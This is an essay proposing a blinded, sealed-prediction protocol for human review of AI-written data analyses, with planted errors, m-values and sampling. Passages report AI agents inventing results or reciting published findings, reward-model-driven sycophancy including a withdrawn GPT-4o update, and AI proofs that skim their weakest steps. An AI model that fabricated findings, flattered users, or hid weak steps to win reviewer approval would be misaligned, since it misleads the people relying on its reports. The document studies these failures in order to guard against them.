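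3. *Record a judgement.* Before they read anything the agent wrote, the reviewers each do a small part of the analysis, or at least write down the range of answers they expect. They also state how certain they are and which choices they think matter most. Fingerprint examiners and the veterinary radiologists worked in this order, but nobody seems to have tested it on data analyses.

4. *Seal it.* The custodian hashes each reviewer's file, together with the rules and the agent's log, and has an outside service timestamp the hashes. First Proof's encrypted answers served the same purpose.

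5. *Show the method without the result.* The custodian removes the estimates, graphs and conclusions, and the reviewers score what remains. Järvinen's surgeons, who interpreted their trial before they knew which group had had surgery, are the closest precedent. Nobody seems to have measured whether this step makes reviewers of AI work more accurate.

6. *Reveal the result and score it.* The reviewers compare it with their sealed answers and judge whether the conclusion follows. The Fermilab physicists also agreed that their method was ready before they learned the number.

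7. *Log every revision.* Reviewers may change a score, but they record when, why and what they had seen by then. The custodian can limit the changes, as in linear sequential unmasking, though nobody seems to have tested such limits on data analyses.

8. *Include planted errors.* The custodian mixes in reports with a known mistake, as LIGO and the dark-matter teams planted signals, and removes them before anyone can use them. This too seems to be untested for reviewers of AI-written analyses.

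No team appears to have tried all eight steps together.

The agent's log from step 2 allows one further check, which Miao and colleagues call the m-value. The team has many agents with different starting beliefs analyse the same data, discards the versions with major errors, and sees where the reported result falls among the rest:

$$m = 2 \times \min(\text{share of results at or below the reported one},\ \text{share at or above it})$$

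If 2% of the acceptable analyses found at least as large a fall in evictions as the agent reported, m is 0.04. The result may still be right, but most reasonable analysts would not have obtained it. On the immigration question, one human team had reported a negative effect 12 standard errors from zero, but its m-value was only 0.03. The comparison analyses cost about $100 in total. The m-value depends on which agents and prompts the team uses, so the team should commit to these in step 1.

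### Proving the order of events

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that a cryptographic commitment must be hiding, so that nobody can read it early, and binding, so that its author cannot change it later. *Foresight Arena* (2026) describes a working commitment system for AI forecasts. When an agent reveals its predictions, a program on a public blockchain checks them against their hash.

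The seal also has to come before the reveal, and careful teams have failed at this. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports a study that registered each step in advance and used OpenTimestamps, a service that records hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain. For three steps, the public record came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so readers have to trust the study's own logs about which came first. *LuthorSQL* (2026), which tests a model that writes database queries, relied on the dates in its developers' private files. It discloses that the developers first saved one experiment's plan and one set of predictions together with the results.

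Neither lapse suggests dishonesty, but both would be easy to prevent. The custodian's software could withhold the agent's report until the outside timestamp is confirmed.

### The risk in writing down an expected answer

A physicist might object that the third step makes reviewers commit to the expectation that blinding is meant to keep out. A reviewer who has predicted that evictions will fall by 5 to 15% may search much harder for faults in a report that shows a rise.

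In the later steps, reviewers score the method before they know whether the result matches their prediction, which limits this risk. If they lower the score after the reveal, the log records the change. A partial analysis is also safer than a guess, because a disagreement gives reviewers something specific to check. For example, a reviewer who counted evictions in one district can compare that count with the agent's. I would ask for a prediction without any analysis only when reviewers have no time for anything else.

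### Choosing errors to plant

Planted errors have to resemble the mistakes that AI systems make. In the Higgs analysis, for example, Moreno and colleagues report that the agents wrote a faulty test of how well their model fitted the data. Until the agents replaced it, the test made every fit look almost perfect, with p-values around 0.99. The error would have reassured a reviewer who saw only that the fit had passed.

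*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes two other kinds. In pilot runs, some agents wrote confident reports whose results were entirely invented, and others repeated published findings from memory instead of analysing the data. Nobody can reliably detect either from a polished report, so reviewers need the code and the full record of what the agent ran. The custodian can plant reports with invented numbers to test whether reviewers open that record.

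### A worked example

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 AI results, 100 of which are wrong. They miss 20% of the errors when they judge before seeing the AI's answer and 50% when they see it first. These numbers are invented, and the gap between them is larger than the evidence supports, since the trial with clinicians found no significant difference in accuracy between the two orders.

Judging first, the reviewers accept 20 wrong results. With the answer in front of them, they accept 50.

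Now suppose the reviewers would make ten of the 100 errors themselves, perhaps because they and the AI system learned the same flawed method. They miss all ten whether or not they judge first. Of the other 90, they miss 18 if they judge first and 45 if they do not. In the table, reviewers are assumed to accept every correct result.

| | Answer shown first | Judging first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results accepted, no shared errors | 50 | 20 |
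| As a share of all accepted results | 5.3% | 2.2% |
| Wrong results accepted, ten shared errors | 55 | 28 |
| As a share of all accepted results | 5.8% | 3.0% |

Changing the order still prevents 27 mistakes. But shared errors now make up 10 of the 28 that remain, compared with 10 of 55 before, so further effort to keep reviewers independent of the AI's answer has diminishing returns.

Planted errors would not reveal the problem, because the custodian can plant only mistakes that somebody has already recognised. The reviewers would miss about 20% of the plants, so the team would expect 20 wrong results among those accepted, when there would actually be 28.

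Judging first may also lead reviewers to reject more correct results, since the vets who recorded an answer first agreed less often with the AI even when it was right. If reviewers reject 5% of the 900 correct results instead of 2%, they reject 45 instead of 18. They would then reject 27 more correct results to catch 27 more wrong ones. That makes sense for drug doses, where a missed error can do serious harm, but not for film recommendations.

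A team could use planted errors to measure the effect of the order on its own reviewers. It would assign reviewers at random to one order or the other and give each group 50 plants. If the true miss rates are 20% and 50%, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{50}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{50}}\approx 0.09$$

A gap of 30 percentage points would then be more than three standard errors. If the second rate were only 30%, each group would need more than 300 plants for the gap to exceed three standard errors. The calculation treats every judgement as independent, so a team with only a few reviewers would need more plants.

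### When the output is the thing to be judged

Klein and Roodman recommend hiding the answer when physicists can separate it from the rest of the work, as at KTeV. But a mathematical proof has no final number to hide, and if the custodian hides the argument, the referees have nothing to read. Klein and Roodman also doubt that any blind method suits an analysis in which people accept or reject events after looking at each one, which is how people review most AI output.

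Outcome assessors in medical trials also judge one case at a time, but they can still be blinded because they can examine a patient without knowing which treatment the patient received. First Proof similarly hid which system had written each proof. A team can also withhold the other reviewers' grades and the AI system's stated confidence.

This keeps a system's reputation from influencing reviewers, but the way the text is written can still influence them. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people who evaluated chatbot answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. The custodian could put every report into a standard form, as Miao and colleagues did with their summaries. But a summary can leave out the line of code that contains the mistake, so reviewers would need to give one score after reading the summary and another after reading the full record. The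 objection matters little for a data analysis, where the result is easy to mask, but much more for an essay or a proof.

### Models that learn what reviewers like

Developers often train language models on human approval, whereas a physicist's preferences do not affect how an electron behaves. People compare pairs of answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

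Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such training makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. If the training is gentle, the change is approximately

$$\text{change in agreement} \approx \beta\,p\,(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{correct}})$$

Here p is how often the model agreed before training, β is the strength of the training, and the bracket is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting the user. If a model agrees 30% of the time, β is 0.2 and agreeing earns 0.5 more reward, the agreement rate rises by about 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5, or two percentage points. If people reward corrections more on average, the same training makes the model agree less.

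Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models score replies higher for agreeing with a user's mistake or for correcting it. For each question in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. The replies that agreed had the higher average score on about 30 to 40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common, and the effect grew with the number of replies. On the other questions, it made agreement less common.

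A commercial product has had this problem too. OpenAI said in May 2025 that an update to GPT-4o had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward, and that this and other changes may together have made the model more sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI released the update despite expert testers' concerns about the model's behaviour, and later withdrew it.

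This evidence concerns users' beliefs and approval. It does not show that models have learned to deceive expert reviewers of data analyses, but the same mechanism would apply if a developer trained a model on those reviewers' verdicts. The model would earn the same reward for a report that hid its weakest step as for a sound one whenever the reviewers missed the difference. Abouzaid and colleagues describe proofs in which the routine parts are meticulously detailed and the hardest steps are covered only briefly. Nobody has shown that training on approval caused this pattern, but it would help a weak proof get past a hurried referee.

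Clever Hans is a better comparison here than electrons. The protocol can copy Pfungst's test of the horse by hiding the reviewers' sealed predictions from the AI system, so that it cannot tailor its output to them. Hiding the predictions does not undo what a model learned in earlier training. The team would also have to keep its verdicts out of future training, or test later models with new reviewers and new planted errors.

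As another safeguard, Shapira and colleagues suggest having someone other than the person who asked the question rate the answers. They suspect that the bias is strongest when the same person does both, because that person may share the mistake in the question. They have not tested this, but it is easy to have someone outside the city's housing office grade a report on the office's subsidy.

### Questions the reviewers cannot answer

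The third step assumes that reviewers can work out at least part of an answer. A First Proof referee could hardly do that in a few hours for a problem that took its contributor months. A sealed guess would add little and might lead the referee to defend it.

But physicists also freeze their procedures without knowing the answer. The muon g-2 analysts could not calculate the true value in advance, yet they could still decide which checks a sound measurement must pass. Before reading a proof, a referee can likewise name the step that looks hardest, which is useful if AI-written proofs tend to treat that step too briefly. For data analyses, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) proposes that journals use AI agents to find the few choices that would change a paper's conclusion and give the referees a list of them. The referees should write their own list first, because otherwise they may look only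 where the agents did.

Even so, experts may not agree on what counts as a serious error. In the study by Miao and colleagues, agreement among the three reviewers' verdicts averaged 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Sealing verdicts keeps them independent but does not make them accurate. The protocol should therefore let reviewers record "cannot judge", and the team should publish how often they do. If most reviewers choose it, the result has not been checked, even if the custodian kept everything secret.

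### Thousands of results a day

Fermilab's physicists unblinded their measurement three times over several years, and hundreds of people could prepare each time. AI agents produce results far faster than that, and much faster than people can check them. Each run in the experiment by Miao and colleagues took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. First Proof's 30 referees met for two days to grade 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. Even at one hour per result, checking 1,000 results a day would take 125 reviewers working eight-hour days.

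The protocol may also work less well with repeated use. Reviewers who learn that the AI is right nine times out of ten have less reason to put effort into their own first answer, and may start writing the answer they expect from the AI.

The usual answer is to sample. The custodian waits until the agents have committed to all 1,000 results, then draws 200 at random for full review. If 10% of the results are wrong and the reviewers catch every error, the estimate will usually be within about four percentage points of the truth. The team would use the planted errors to correct for those the reviewers miss. Sampling measures how reliable the system is, but it doesn't find the mistakes in the other 800 results. A hospital could accept that for routine summaries but would need to review every result that changes a patient's treatment.

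AI reviewers could check the rest, but they are also prone to anchoring. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examined an AI system that assessed many comments on the same scientific paper in a single conversation. Its early judgements influenced later ones. In one case, it mistook the paper's subject and then judged correct comments against the wrong subject. Starting a new session for each item, as JFC does for each task, should reduce anchoring, but not the blind spots that a reviewer shares with a system built on the same model.

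### Errors that reviewers and AI share

Klein and Roodman say blind analysis solves "one and only one problem", and the ten shared errors in the worked example fall outside it. A reviewer who believes that the city's eviction records are complete, when they leave out informal evictions, will approve an analysis that makes the same assumption, even without seeing the AI's answer.

Recording an answer first could even make a shared error harder to correct, because the AI's matching answer looks to the reviewer like independent confirmation. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites research in which people gave more weight to a wrong AI estimate when it matched their own initial mistake.

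Adding reviewers of the same kind reduces only the errors that the reviewers don't share. In the example, a second reviewer who also judges first, and whose ordinary misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, would reduce the 18 ordinary misses to about four. The ten shared misses would remain, for a total of about 14. A third reviewer would bring the total to about 11.

A different method has a better chance. A second way of calculating the muon prediction, for example, cast doubt on the first. For the subsidy, a reviewer could telephone a random sample of households instead of using the court records. A different AI model is a cheaper but weaker check. When Moreno and colleagues gave the same Higgs task to three models, two found a signal strength near or somewhat above the expected value of 1, and the third found a slightly negative one. All three results were compatible within their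 large uncertainties, and each model ran only once. The models did not simply copy one another, but they may have learned the same mistakes from the same papers.

The sealed answers cannot prevent the error, but they are still useful. If the city later discovers the missing evictions, it can check them to see which reviewers had made the same assumption before reading the report. Those reviewers need better data. Others may have noticed the gap and then let the AI's answer change their minds, in which case they need a stricter rule on revisions.
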